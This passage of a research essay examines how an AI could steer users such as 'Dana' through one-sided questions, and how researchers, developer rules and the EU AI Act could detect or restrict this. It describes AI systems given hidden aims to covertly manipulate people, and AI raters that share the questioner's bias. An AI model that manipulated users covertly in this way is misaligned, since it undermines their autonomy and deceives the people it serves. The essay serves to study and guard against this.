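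The table matches the four measures to the nearest MITI codes. The agreement figures come from *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention*, in which two raters used an older version of MITI on recorded weight-loss consultations. The figures are intraclass correlations, where 1 means the raters agreed perfectly and values near 0 mean their scores were barely related.

| Transcript measure | Nearest code | Agreement between raters |
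|---|---|---|
| Presuppositions | None | None reported |
| Questions for each side | Open questions; closed questions | 0.53; 0.65 |
| Answers followed up | Evocation (drawing out the client's own reasons) | 0.34 |
| Summaries | Complex reflections | 0.63 |

The figures are imprecise. The estimate for evocation, for instance, is compatible with anything from no agreement to fairly good agreement. Still, raters seem to find it easier to count things than to give an overall score. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* left out the overall MITI scores because raters disagreed too much, but kept the counts. Overall scores can be reliable, though. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) report good to excellent agreement on most codes after their two raters practised together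 and discussed their disagreements.

That study also shows why a coding scheme for skill can mislead people who are looking for steering. Jha and colleagues had language models write the counsellor's lines in 34 real sessions on substance use. A complex reflection adds meaning or emphasis to what the client said, and the MITI treats a high proportion of them as a sign of skill. Of the models' reflections, 96% were complex, compared with 39% of the human psychiatrist's. An AI like this would almost always add something when it repeated Dana's words to her. The gap is partly due to length, because coders give each turn one reflection code and mark it as complex if any part of it is. The models typically wrote 27 to 46 words per turn, compared with the psychiatrist's seven.

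The MITI also leaves out what the client says, as CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* notes. The longer Motivational Interviewing Skills Code (MISC) covers both speakers. Coders sort each of the client's remarks into change talk, sustain talk or neither. The same three categories would work for the reasons that a question invites.

*Rate My Therapist* cites estimates that human coders need 85 to 120 minutes to code 20 minutes of conversation, so a company with millions of conversations would need AI coders. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) tested an automated version of the MISC on 821 remarks against four human coders. Agreement was 0.68 for the counsellor's remarks and 0.67 for the client's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But *CAMI* (2025) reports that GPT-4o labelled counsellors' strategies correctly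 only 53.6% of the time on one set of conversations and 47.2% on another. AI coders will probably be better at deciding which side a question favours than at choosing from a long list of techniques.

Even a reliable count needs a standard to compare it with. The scores that mark a competent counsellor come from expert consensus rather than research, according to *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of motivational interviewing for vets. Steering has no such consensus, so nobody can say whether a ratio of seven questions to two is too high.

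### Guessing the hidden aim

An opposite-goal comparison needs no threshold because it compares the AI with itself. Suppose researchers recruit 20 people who are undecided about leaving their jobs. For each person, they toss a coin to decide whether the AI gets a hidden instruction to move them towards leaving or staying. The AI may only ask questions. The researchers then delete everything except those questions and give the 20 transcripts to a rater, who guesses which instruction the AI had in each one.

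Suppose the rater gets 16 out of 20 right. Someone guessing blindly would average ten. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of right and wrong guesses. Of these, 4,845 contain exactly 16 right guesses, 1,140 contain 17, 190 contain 18, 20 contain 19, and one contains all 20. That makes 6,196 patterns, so someone guessing blindly would get at least 16 right about 0.6% of the time. The rater could therefore almost certainly tell the aim from the questions.

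Tossing a coin for each person also avoids the problem with Argyle's text analysis, where the transcripts could have differed because the people themselves differed, and it keeps the arithmetic simple. If the researchers had assigned exactly ten people to each aim and told the rater, her guesses would not be independent, and the chance of getting at least 16 right would be about 1.2%.

A poor score would be harder to interpret. If the rater got 12 of 20 right, the result would be weak evidence for or against steering, because she would do at least that well by guessing about 25% of the time. If she had the same success rate over 200 transcripts, with 120 right, she would do at least that well by guessing only about 0.3% of the time. Detecting subtle steering therefore takes a few hundred transcripts.

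The rater's expectations matter too. In the study by Jha and colleagues, two psychiatrists guessed whether a human or a model had written the counsellor's lines, knowing that models had written two-thirds of the transcripts. They were right 56% of the time, less than the 67% they could have scored by always guessing "AI". The researchers therefore calculated *d′* ("d-prime"), which measures how well a rater can tell two things apart regardless of which answer she favours. A value of 0 means that she can't tell them apart at all. The psychiatrists scored 0.17 for one model and 0.25 for the other. By comparison, if the coin had produced ten transcripts of each kind and the rater in the example had got eight of each right, her *d′* would be about 1.7.

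The four measures might show how the AI steered, which the guessing test doesn't. Researchers could compare the counts for the two aims to see whether they differ most in presuppositions, question counts, follow-ups or summaries, though they would have to restore the summaries to the transcripts to count them. They could also give both versions of the AI the same message from Dana, as Jha's study did when it showed every model the same client remarks. The message would contain three complaints and two things she likes, and the researchers would record what each version asked about next. Any consistent difference would have to come from the aim, because Dana's words would be identical. This works for only one turn at a time, since her next answer would depend on the question.

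A comparison like this shows what an AI can do when told to steer people, but Poungpeth and colleagues found that models behave differently without such instructions. The researchers should include a third group in which the AI has no hidden aim, and ask the rater to guess its aim anyway. If she guesses that the AI was trying to get people to leave in 16 of the 20 conversations in this group, it may lean that way by default. To learn whether the questions changed anyone's mind, the researchers would also have to measure people's views.

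### When the counts mislead

A transcript can be lopsided even if the AI didn't steer. If Dana writes three paragraphs about her missed dinners and nothing about her colleagues, an attentive AI will ask about the dinners, so more of its questions will favour leaving even though Dana set the direction. Moyers and colleagues address a similar problem by telling coders not to penalise a counsellor whose client offers no change talk. Comparing follow-ups helps here because it shows how the AI responded to the reasons Dana gave, but it can't help if she gave reasons on only one side.

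Requiring equal numbers of questions about each side would not solve this. If Dana's manager had been threatening her, an AI that kept asking what she liked about the job would be less fair. However, an innocent imbalance can still do harm. An AI that only follows Dana's lead may get her to dwell on the dinners for an hour without ever asking what she would miss. A coder can reasonably record that the AI never asked about the other side without accusing it of steering.

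Steering can also be too slight to see in any one conversation. Suppose an AI talks to Dana on 30 evenings and asks ten questions each time about the pros and cons of her job, six of them about reasons to leave. If it chose between pros and cons by tossing a fair coin, it would ask at least six questions about leaving on about 38% of evenings, so a coder who sees one evening has no reason for concern. Over the month, 180 of the 300 questions are about leaving, and coin tosses would produce at least that many only about three times in 10,000. The real evidence would be somewhat weaker, because one question often leads to the next, so they aren't independent like coin tosses. But methods that sample one segment or label one reply at a time would probably miss the pattern. Costello and colleagues, for example, judged whether a model was trying to persuade from its first substantive reply, which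 works for an AI that states its case at the start but not for one that opens with a neutral question.

Summaries make this worse if the AI remembers them. If the AI gives Dana a slanted summary on Monday, it can treat that summary as fact on Thursday and ask, "Since it's only the pension keeping you there, how much would you need to save?" A coder who reads only Thursday's conversation can see that the question assumes something, but not that the assumption came from the AI's own summary. To trace it, she would need Dana's whole history, which Dana may not want anyone to read.

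AI raters may also share the questioner's bias. If an AI asks mostly about reasons to leave because its training has taught it that unhappy people should change jobs, a rater with similar training may rate those questions as neutral. In the audit of everyday conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the rater and one of the five models studied. It found Reflective Thinking in its own replies 6.9 points more often than average. It may have asked more questions of that kind, or it may have recognised them more easily when they were written in its own style.

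Using several models doesn't guarantee independent ratings. Costello and colleagues had five models from different developers rate the social media posts. The models' scores correlated with one another at 0.92 on average, but their combined score correlated with a human coder's at only 0.77. The comparison is not exact, because the human coded a smaller sample that the researchers chose as a hard test, and one person's ratings also contain errors. Still, agreement among AI raters can overstate how well they match human judgment.

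Researchers can test a rater for a lean by giving it mirror-image transcripts. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in direction, such as one where the user is certain that somebody behaved badly and one where the user is certain that they didn't. Researchers could similarly change "What is staying costing you?" to "What would leaving cost you?" and reverse every other question. A fair rater should find the two versions equally slanted in opposite directions. If it calls the questions about staying biased and the questions about leaving balanced, the rater itself leans, and the researchers should also have people who disagree about such decisions rate the transcripts.

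## Measuring what the questions did to people

A transcript can show that an AI asked Dana mostly about the drawbacks of her job, but not whether the questions changed her mind. She may have ignored them, or decided to leave before the conversation started. To find out how such questions affect people, researchers have to measure people's views before and after a conversation and compare them with the views of similar people who had a different conversation. They also need a way to judge whether a change was good, since a conversation can inform people as well as mislead them.

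### Deliberation as a standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens what they think of some policies and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the policies in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the same questions again. The change in their average answer suggests how public opinion would shift if everyone had the time and resources to think the policies through.

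Hewitt and colleagues used four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, which covered 65 proposals on 12 topics. Six topics were about how chatbots should behave, and the rest were about voting, energy, taxes and benefits. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly gave each person one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, while the control group chatted with it about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone. People rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the chat.

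Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI discussions. This association was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). It was not significant in the control group (p = 0.46 and 0.26), and Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic made the difference. That conclusion is plausible, but the control group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect.

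Individual ratings moved by 0.94 points on average for the political proposals and 1.30 for the chatbot ones. These figures count moves in either direction, so they include the small random changes that appear whenever people answer the same question twice.

Deliberation in the polls had brought people's views closer together, reducing the standard deviation by 0.13 points and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31. The AI discussions did not have this effect. After them, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points higher and the party gap had barely changed. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a group of strangers with opposing views is less likely to do.

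People who disagree about policy can still accept this standard. A Republican and a Democrat who disagree about a wealth tax may both think that balanced information and a discussion with opponents are a fair way to reconsider it. Participants also learn things they didn't know, and Hewitt and colleagues argue that participants change their minds mainly because they come across reasons they find convincing. If an AI moves people in the same directions as this process does, that is some evidence that its influence is benign. If it moves them the opposite way on an issue where its maker stands to profit, someone should investigate.

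But matching a past poll doesn't show that any individual reasoned well. Suppose deliberation raised average support for a wealth tax from 5 to 6. An AI could produce the same rise with an invented story about a billionaire who pays no tax. It could also do so by moving half its users up three points and the other half down one. Hewitt and colleagues accept that an AI may reach the same result in a different way, and they advise against training models to match the polls. They also point out that an AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll did, and that it would then be wrong to penalise the AI for the difference.

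The benchmark can't assess Dana's conversation. No sample of citizens has deliberated about whether she should resign, and she couldn't learn from their average answer how much to value dinner with her daughter. The benchmark also provides little evidence about the effects of an AI's questions, because in the opening message the researchers supplied, the user asks to put a few questions to the model. To measure those effects, a trial has to vary the questions the AI asks.

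### Why neutral questions need their own control

An AI can change people's views without favouring a side, just by getting them to think. Psychologists call this the mere-thought effect. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) showed 64 students four- or eight-adjective descriptions of fictitious people. The students rated how much they liked each person, then spent 90 seconds either thinking about that person or filling in an unrelated questionnaire. After the students had thought about the person, 52% of ratings became more extreme in the direction they already leaned, compared with 39% after the questionnaire.

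The difference came almost entirely from the four-adjective descriptions. Tesser and Cowan reasoned that people who know little about someone can easily imagine further traits that fit their first impression. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011) call this the traditional explanation in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* and explore another, which concerns how people regard their own thoughts.

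Even a brief follow-up question may have an effect like this. In *Rating our certainty*, Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026) had 200 people rate paintings and another 200 rate their agreement with general beliefs about society. Half of each group also said how confident they were after every rating. Their ratings were more extreme than the other half's (*d* of 0.28 and 0.29), though both differences only just reached statistical significance. The average rating was about the same. In a third experiment, people estimated when the paintings were made, and the confidence question made their answers less extreme. Double and colleagues suggest that asking people how sure they are makes them defend their opinions but become more cautious about facts.

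A trial that compares only averages could miss such an effect. If open questions moved half the participants up by 11 points and the other half down by 9, the average would rise by just one point. Researchers should therefore also report how spread out people's views are. In DeliberationBench, views spread out more after the AI discussions, but not significantly more than in the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07). If the difference is real, the mere-thought effect is another possible explanation, since people may simply have thought for longer about opinions they already held.

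Questions can also affect what people do. If an AI asks Dana whether she intends to apply for other jobs this year, she may become more likely to apply. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of this question-behaviour effect and found a small average increase in the behaviour asked about (*d* = 0.24). In one study it describes, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who later reported exercising from 14% to 26%. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviours. None of the main explanations, including cognitive dissonance, had much support.

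Later work is less encouraging about changing behaviour this way. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on that review with the same title, judged the case for using the effect in public health to be limited. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 studies with about 104,000 people and found an effect of only 0.06. In trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Results varied widely between studies, so some questions may still change behaviour, but asking about an intention probably does little on average.

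Miles and colleagues worried mainly that a small effect of this kind can distort a trial. Filling in a survey before talking to an AI may itself change how people respond to the conversation. Researchers could check for this by giving the first survey to only a random half of the participants.

### A worked trial

Steering people towards resigning would be hard to justify, so suppose the trial is about whether a town should close its centre to cars. Researchers randomly divide residents into four groups. In three of them, an AI asks six questions and makes no claims. Everyone then rates their support for the closure from 0 to 100. The numbers in this example are invented.

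| Group | Example of a question | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | None | 50 |
| Open questions | "How would closing the centre to cars affect you?" | 51 |
| Questions leading towards the closure | "What would you enjoy about a quieter centre?" | 56 |
| Questions leading away from it | "How would people who can't walk far reach the shops?" | 46 |

Open questioning raised support by one point, from 50 to 51. The effect of steering was five points, which is half the gap between the last two groups, (56 − 46) / 2.

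We subtract one leading group's average from the other's and halve the gap, because the two groups were led in opposite directions. People in both groups answered six questions about the closure and spent time thinking about it, so whatever effect that had on the averages cancels out in the subtraction. Subtracting 50 from 56 would be simpler, but the resulting six points would include the one point that open questions produced without favouring either side.

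The open-question group shows whether the two pushes were equally strong. Here its average is midway between those of the two leading groups, five points from each. If the group led away from the closure had averaged 50 instead of 46, half the gap between the leading groups would be three points, but one set of questions would have moved people by five points and the other by one. Reporting only the three-point figure would hide that residents were easier to lead towards the closure than away from it.

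Measuring the effect of open questions in this trial would take far more people than measuring steering. If the standard deviation of ratings is 20 points, about 64 people in each leading group would give an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point gap. Detecting the one-point effect of open questions would take roughly 6,300 people in each of the other two groups. A company could therefore run a reasonably large trial, find no significant effect of its ordinary questions, and wrongly announce that they are neutral. The first group should also chat with the AI about something unrelated, as people did in DeliberationBench. Otherwise the one-point effect could come simply from talking to an AI.

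To compare asking with telling, the researchers could add two groups in which the AI makes the same points as claims, such as "A centre without cars would be quieter" and "People who can't walk far would struggle to reach the shops." The political trials with AI interviewers did not match the content of questions and claims in this way. If the claims groups averaged 58 and 44, claims would have steered people by seven points, compared with five for questions. If they averaged 54 and 48, claims would have steered people by only three points, which would be good evidence that people's own reasons persuade them more than reasons the AI gives them.

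If people in the claims groups type comments on each claim, they may come up with reasons of their own, and both methods would then involve some self-persuasion. They could instead rate how clearly the AI expressed each claim, which would keep them reading without asking them to argue.

### Whose reasons, and which ones are missing

The five points of steering don't show whether people noticed where their reasons came from. To find out, the researchers could ask everyone to list their reasons after the final rating and mark each as their own idea or the AI's, then check the lists against the transcripts. Suppose a resident lists quieter streets, cleaner air and safer cycling, and marks all three as her own, but the transcript shows that the AI's questions introduced the first two. She may have believed both already, so one list proves little. But if people in the leading groups claimed many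 more of the AI's reasons as their own than people in the open group did, the questions probably supplied reasons that people later thought were their own.

Where people think a reason came from may also affect how much it influences them. *Where Did This Thought Come From?* reports experiments in which people wrote down thoughts about topics such as diets and plastic surgery. The researchers then led some to believe that the thoughts were their own and others that the thoughts had come from outside. In the first experiment, people relied more on thoughts they believed were their own. If the same is true of reasons suggested by an AI, a resident who takes credit for the AI's point about noise should give it more weight than one who remembers where it came from.

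The researchers should also ask everyone to write the best case against their own conclusion. Raters who don't know which group each person was in could count the reasons and judge whether an opponent would recognise the case. If the open group averaged three good reasons for the other side and the leading groups averaged one, the leading questions would have narrowed what people could consider as well as changing their opinions.

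These lists should come after the opinion rating and have a time limit. Tesser and Cowan had students list their thoughts and found no difference between those who had been thinking and those who had been distracted. They suspected that without a time limit, students added things that had not been on their minds earlier. Students also reported that making the list changed how they felt.

The trial should record behaviour separately, for instance by offering everyone a real petition about the closure. In experiments with petitions, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation across 15 conditions between an AI's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. How much people said they had learned closely tracked the effect on attitudes but, in a second study, not the effect on behaviour.

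### Eighteen weeks later

Whether the change lasts is the hardest outcome to measure. Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed people for 18 weeks after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The AI argued that buying and selling kidneys should be legal, and participants could reply three times. Depending on the group, the AI appealed to overall welfare, moral duty or emotion, or used a story. A control group wrote a short paragraph explaining their own view. Everyone rated their attitude from 1 to 9 before and after, and again at one, seven and 18 weeks.

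| Time after the conversation | People still taking part | Chatbot groups compared with control (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 632 | 0.42 | Yes |
| 1 week | 499 | 0.26 | Yes |
| 7 weeks | 449 | 0.14 | No |
| 18 weeks | 350 | 0.13 | No |

Sheen concludes that the change persisted for 18 weeks, because people who had talked to the chatbot were still more favourable than at the start (4.27 against 3.95). But isolating the chatbot's effect requires comparing them with the control group, and by seven weeks that difference was no longer significant. Some effect may well have remained, but by the end the control group had only about 85 people, too few to detect a small effect. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.13 would take around 930 people in each of two equal groups at the last follow-up, or about 1,700 in each at the start if 45% dropped out, as they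 did here.

A second study with GPT-4o, on kidney markets and free trade, began with 867 people, of whom 678 remained after a week. By then, the chatbot groups no longer differed significantly from the control group. People who remembered the conversation more vividly had changed their attitudes slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but how accurately they remembered its arguments made no difference. People may sometimes keep a conclusion after they have forgotten the reasons for it. If that also happens with questions, asking Dana a month later why she decided to leave might not reveal what had persuaded her.

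The control group in the first study gives some reassurance about neutral questions. These people explained their own view in writing, and their average attitude did not change (*d* = 0.04), though Sheen does not report whether writing made their views more extreme.

Sheen's chatbot made arguments, and the thesis lists Socratic questioning as a topic for future research, so we can't tell how fast the effect of leading questions fades. In the British political trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of an AI's arguments remained after a month. If claims in the worked trial steered people by seven points and kept 40% of that effect after a month, while questions steered them by five points and kept 70%, questions would then have the larger effect, at 3.5 points against 2.8.

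Researchers studying an AI that people talk to every day would need to measure its effects during the period of use as well as afterwards. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, participants answered a question about basic income every week, and their answers gave no clear sign that the chatbot's influence was building up.

### Telling people the aim

Researchers can also test whether people keep their new view after learning what the AI was trying to do. At the end of the car trial, they could tell people in the leading groups which side the AI had favoured, show them the questions it would have asked to favour the other side, and have them rate the closure again. If the averages moved from 56 to 53 and from 46 to 49, steering would fall from five points to two, meaning people had given up three-fifths of the change.

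The open group should also get a message, saying that the AI had no aim, because any prompt to reconsider might change some ratings. Researchers should interpret the result cautiously. Some people may overcorrect and reject a good reason because a biased questioner drew it out. Others may keep a view because they don't want to admit that a chatbot influenced them.

Most existing experiments disclosed the aim earlier. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted their attitudes by 12.6 points when they had no information about it and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as an AI. When people also saw its aim and instructions before the chat, the shift fell to 6.3 points. These participants reported arguing back more in their heads, which suggests the disclosure changed how they took part in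 the conversation.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) disclosed the AI's aim during the conversation instead. Their 488 participants asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that named the AI's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives as they appeared, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's objective. In earlier interviews, one user of a prototype had sensed that the AI was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and found the labels made it clearer.

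Researchers can test whether people resist an AI's influence by disclosing it before or during a conversation, or whether they still accept the result by disclosing it afterwards. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a design closer to the second kind, in which people learned that an AI had been promoting certain products and could then revise an earlier decision about whether to keep what they had chosen. Even when people were told at the start that the chatbot would promote some products, more than half still chose promoted ones.

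A warning about leading questions would also need to be more specific than a warning about claims. A resident who reads "This AI wants you to support the closure" knows to be careful, but she has no claim to doubt. A warning such as "It has not asked you about people who can't walk far" would give her a missing consideration to think about.

### Why feeling autonomous proves little

People who persuade themselves should say they made up their own minds whether or not someone steered them, because they did come up with the reasons. Asking them would therefore reveal little about steering, though it would take much less work. Suppose 90% of people who answered open questions say the decision was their own, and so do 88% of people who answered leading questions. If Dana was equally likely to be in either group and says the decision was her own, the chance that she got leading questions falls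 only from 50% to about 49.4%.

Putting effort into an answer may create this feeling of ownership. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared ordinary ChatGPT with interfaces that made people do more of the work, and with writing alone. People felt more ownership of the result with each of the more demanding interfaces than with ordinary ChatGPT, and felt the most when they wrote alone. They attributed this to how much of the thinking and wording had been theirs. An AI that asks one-sided questions leaves nearly all the wording to the user, so she could feel strong ownership of an answer even though the AI chose its direction.

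People are also poor judges of whether their views have changed. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment evaluated two studies with opposite findings. Both sides reported that their views had grown stronger. People in later experiments reported the same, but researchers who measured their attitudes directly found no such change and, if anything, a slight move towards the middle. The 44% of people in DeliberationBench who said that a conversation had changed their views may have been just as mistaken, either overestimating or underestimating the change.

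How much people trust or enjoy a chatbot is also a weak indicator of how much it influences them. Users in DeliberationBench rated some models much more accurate and enjoyable than others, yet the models had similar effects on their opinions. In the eight-week experiment, people whose chatbot had covertly argued against them trusted it about as much as other participants trusted theirs. They suspected it of trying to persuade them only slightly more (0.13 standard deviations), compared with an increase of 1.55 standard deviations after a single openly persuasive conversation.

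Dana's feeling that the decision is hers still matters, and if an AI made her feel pushed, that would be a separate problem. But her answer would be better evidence if she gave it after seeing and answering the questions the AI had left out, then taking a few weeks to reconsider.

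## Whether rules against manipulation reach questions

If a trial showed that an AI's one-sided questions had moved people like Dana towards resigning, the AI might have broken a rule even if none of the questions contained a falsehood. Developers' written rules cover selective emphasis as well as lies, and the European Union's ban on manipulative AI does not require a false statement. Proving a breach would be harder, because most of these rules depend on an aim or a harm that a transcript may not show.

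### What developers have written

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz). Taken literally, this default would rule out steering Dana by any means, including questions. But OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* includes an example in which a developer tells a maths tutor to withhold the solution and guide a pupil towards it with hints, so OpenAI evidently did not object to leading questions in themselves.

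OpenAI revised its Model Spec in 2025. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it asked for "avoiding steering users with an agenda". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the revision prohibited steering people by emphasising or omitting key perspectives, and barred developers from having a model pose as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda.

This rule fits Dana's case well. Suppose her hospital wants to shrink the billing office without paying anyone redundancy, so it gives the staff an AI career coach with hidden instructions to ask mostly about reasons to leave. The coach poses as neutral but emphasises one side, so it breaks the rule even if it never makes a claim.

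The rule is harder to apply if nobody gave the AI an aim. Training might leave a model with a tendency to ask unhappy workers mostly about their unhappiness. Its questions could shift Dana's view just as far, but it would be unclear whose agenda they served. Maginative's examples are climate policy and taxation, where the main perspectives are well known. Nobody has a list of the considerations in Dana's decision, so a model with no information about her pension could leave it out.

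The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also contains a broader commitment. OpenAI will not allow people to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. The hospital's coach would probably count as targeted.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them are relevant to questions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty and transparency covers what a model knows, what it does and what it is unsure about. Under human agency, a model should leave people better able to make sense of their situation and decide what to do. A model that asks one-sided questions could fail to do this even if it says nothing untrue.

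In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new spec with the old one and found them similar in practice, with the strictest commitments unchanged. The 2025 rule against steering therefore probably still reflects what OpenAI wants. Mowshowitz also quotes a new passage about people who might change their minds if they thought for longer. Under this passage, a model can raise "overlooked consequences" and help the person reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

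This passage allows an AI to ask Dana about her evenings if it thinks she is overlooking them. But if it predicts that she will leave and then asks only questions that lead her to leave, it has substituted its prediction for her decision. Both conversations could open with "What is staying costing you?", so a rater would have to read further to tell them apart.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another change, made in August, that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The change presumably concerns premises in users' messages. An AI that asks "When did you stop enjoying the work?" supplies the unsupported premise that the person has stopped enjoying it, and it would make sense to apply the same standard to the AI's own questions.

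*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to guide its Claude models, also covers more than false claims. Anthropic asks Claude not to create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements, and not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their capacity to reason. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, Anthropic treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong.

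The point about framing would apply to Dana if the questions left her thinking that her job had almost nothing in its favour. The point about disclosure would apply to the hospital's coach, but it might miss a habit from training, because a model that has not detected the slant in its questions would have no discomfort about disclosing it.

Neither company's document guarantees how its models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports.

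### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when three further conditions are met. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

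A leading question could be a purposefully manipulative technique. It isn't subliminal, because Dana can read it, and it needn't be deceptive. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion. A lawful persuader is open about its objectives, gives people relevant and accurate information, and supports their ability to choose freely. The hospital's coach does none of this. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's courts ultimately decide what the article means.

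The condition about harm excludes many cases. If Dana resigns eighteen months too early and loses both her pension and her redundancy pay, she can make a good case that she suffered significant financial harm. If she finds a better job within a month, she probably can't, even though the coach asked her the same questions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, note that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. Their evaluation for Google DeepMind also counts failed attempts, because developers have to test a model before they can see what harm it does.

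It would also be hard to prove that Dana would otherwise have stayed. Suppose a trial found that 12% of staff resigned after balanced questions and 20% after the coach's questions. The coach would account for 8 of every 20 resignations in the second group, but nobody could tell whether Dana's was one of them. The ban covers effects on groups, though, so a regulator might be able to rely on such a trial without proving why any one person resigned.

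The Act's preamble excludes lawful psychological treatment from the ban if the treatment meets medical standards and the patient has consented, which should protect motivational interviewing in a clinic. But the preamble also states that a regulator doesn't have to show that a developer intended the harm.

### What makes influence manipulative

Laws and company rules use the word "manipulation" without settling what it means. In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the philosopher Robert Noggle groups the main theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a form of trickery, or as a form of pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a fourth view, that manipulation is hidden influence. These theories lead to the same conclusion about the AI that asked Dana about both sides, but to different conclusions about the one that asked only about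 reasons to leave.

One view is that manipulation bypasses reason, getting a result without the person thinking it through, with subliminal advertising as the standard example. But Dana does think when she recalls the dinners and the evening course, compares them, and draws a conclusion that follows from what she has considered. However, she considered only part of what matters to her, and the AI chose which part.

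A defender of the theory could reply that the AI bypassed Dana's choice of what to think about. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the theory by the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, in which an influence bypasses reason if it works outside a person's awareness and rational evaluation. Dana may be unaware that the AI is selecting what she thinks about. But she may be equally unaware when it selects even-handedly, so her lack of awareness can't be what makes one-sided selection wrong. If we say instead that people reason properly only when they consider everything relevant, most ordinary advice would count as manipulation, because advisers always leave something out.

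Noggle's trickery theory handles selection better. In this theory, a manipulator tries to put someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or a distorted sense of what matters. Dana would be in a faulty state if she gave the dinners too much weight because she had spent an hour thinking about them, even if she believed nothing false about her job. In an early version of the theory, Noggle judged faults by the manipulator's own standards, so an AI that sincerely rated dinners above pensions would not be tricking her. If we judge by some other standard, we need to know how much the dinners matter to Dana, and only she can tell us.

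Pressure is easier to recognise. Nagging and emotional blackmail don't force anyone to agree, but they make refusing unpleasant. One question about Dana's evenings puts little pressure on her, but if the AI asked "Have you thought any more about leaving?" every evening for a month, it might wear her down even if it stated its aim openly.

On the hidden-influence theory, manipulation means intentionally and covertly exploiting weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. The influence of the hospital's coach is covert and intentional, and it also seems to exploit a weakness, since people tend to judge by whatever has just come to mind. A questioning habit that an AI picked up in training would be covert but not intentional, so it would fall outside the definition.

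El-Sayed and colleagues note that the philosopher Michael Klenk disputes that manipulation must be covert. A guilt trip can work even on someone who recognizes it. Klenk argues that manipulators are careless, in that they choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see the reasons they have. This theory may suit an AI questioner best, because it doesn't require finding a secret intention. Researchers could check whether the coach's questions depend on what would help the employee. If it asks a happy employee and a miserable one for the same reasons to leave, their actual reasons didn't influence its questions.

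The table applies these theories to the three conversations, assuming the AI that tells Dana to leave gives true reasons and has no ulterior motive.

| Manipulation as | Telling Dana to leave | One-sided questions | Questions about both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | Disputed, since she reasons from a selection | No |
| Trickery | No | Yes, if they are meant to distort what matters to her | No |
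| Pressure | Only if the AI keeps insisting | Only if it keeps returning to the subject | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if the aim is deliberate and secret | No |
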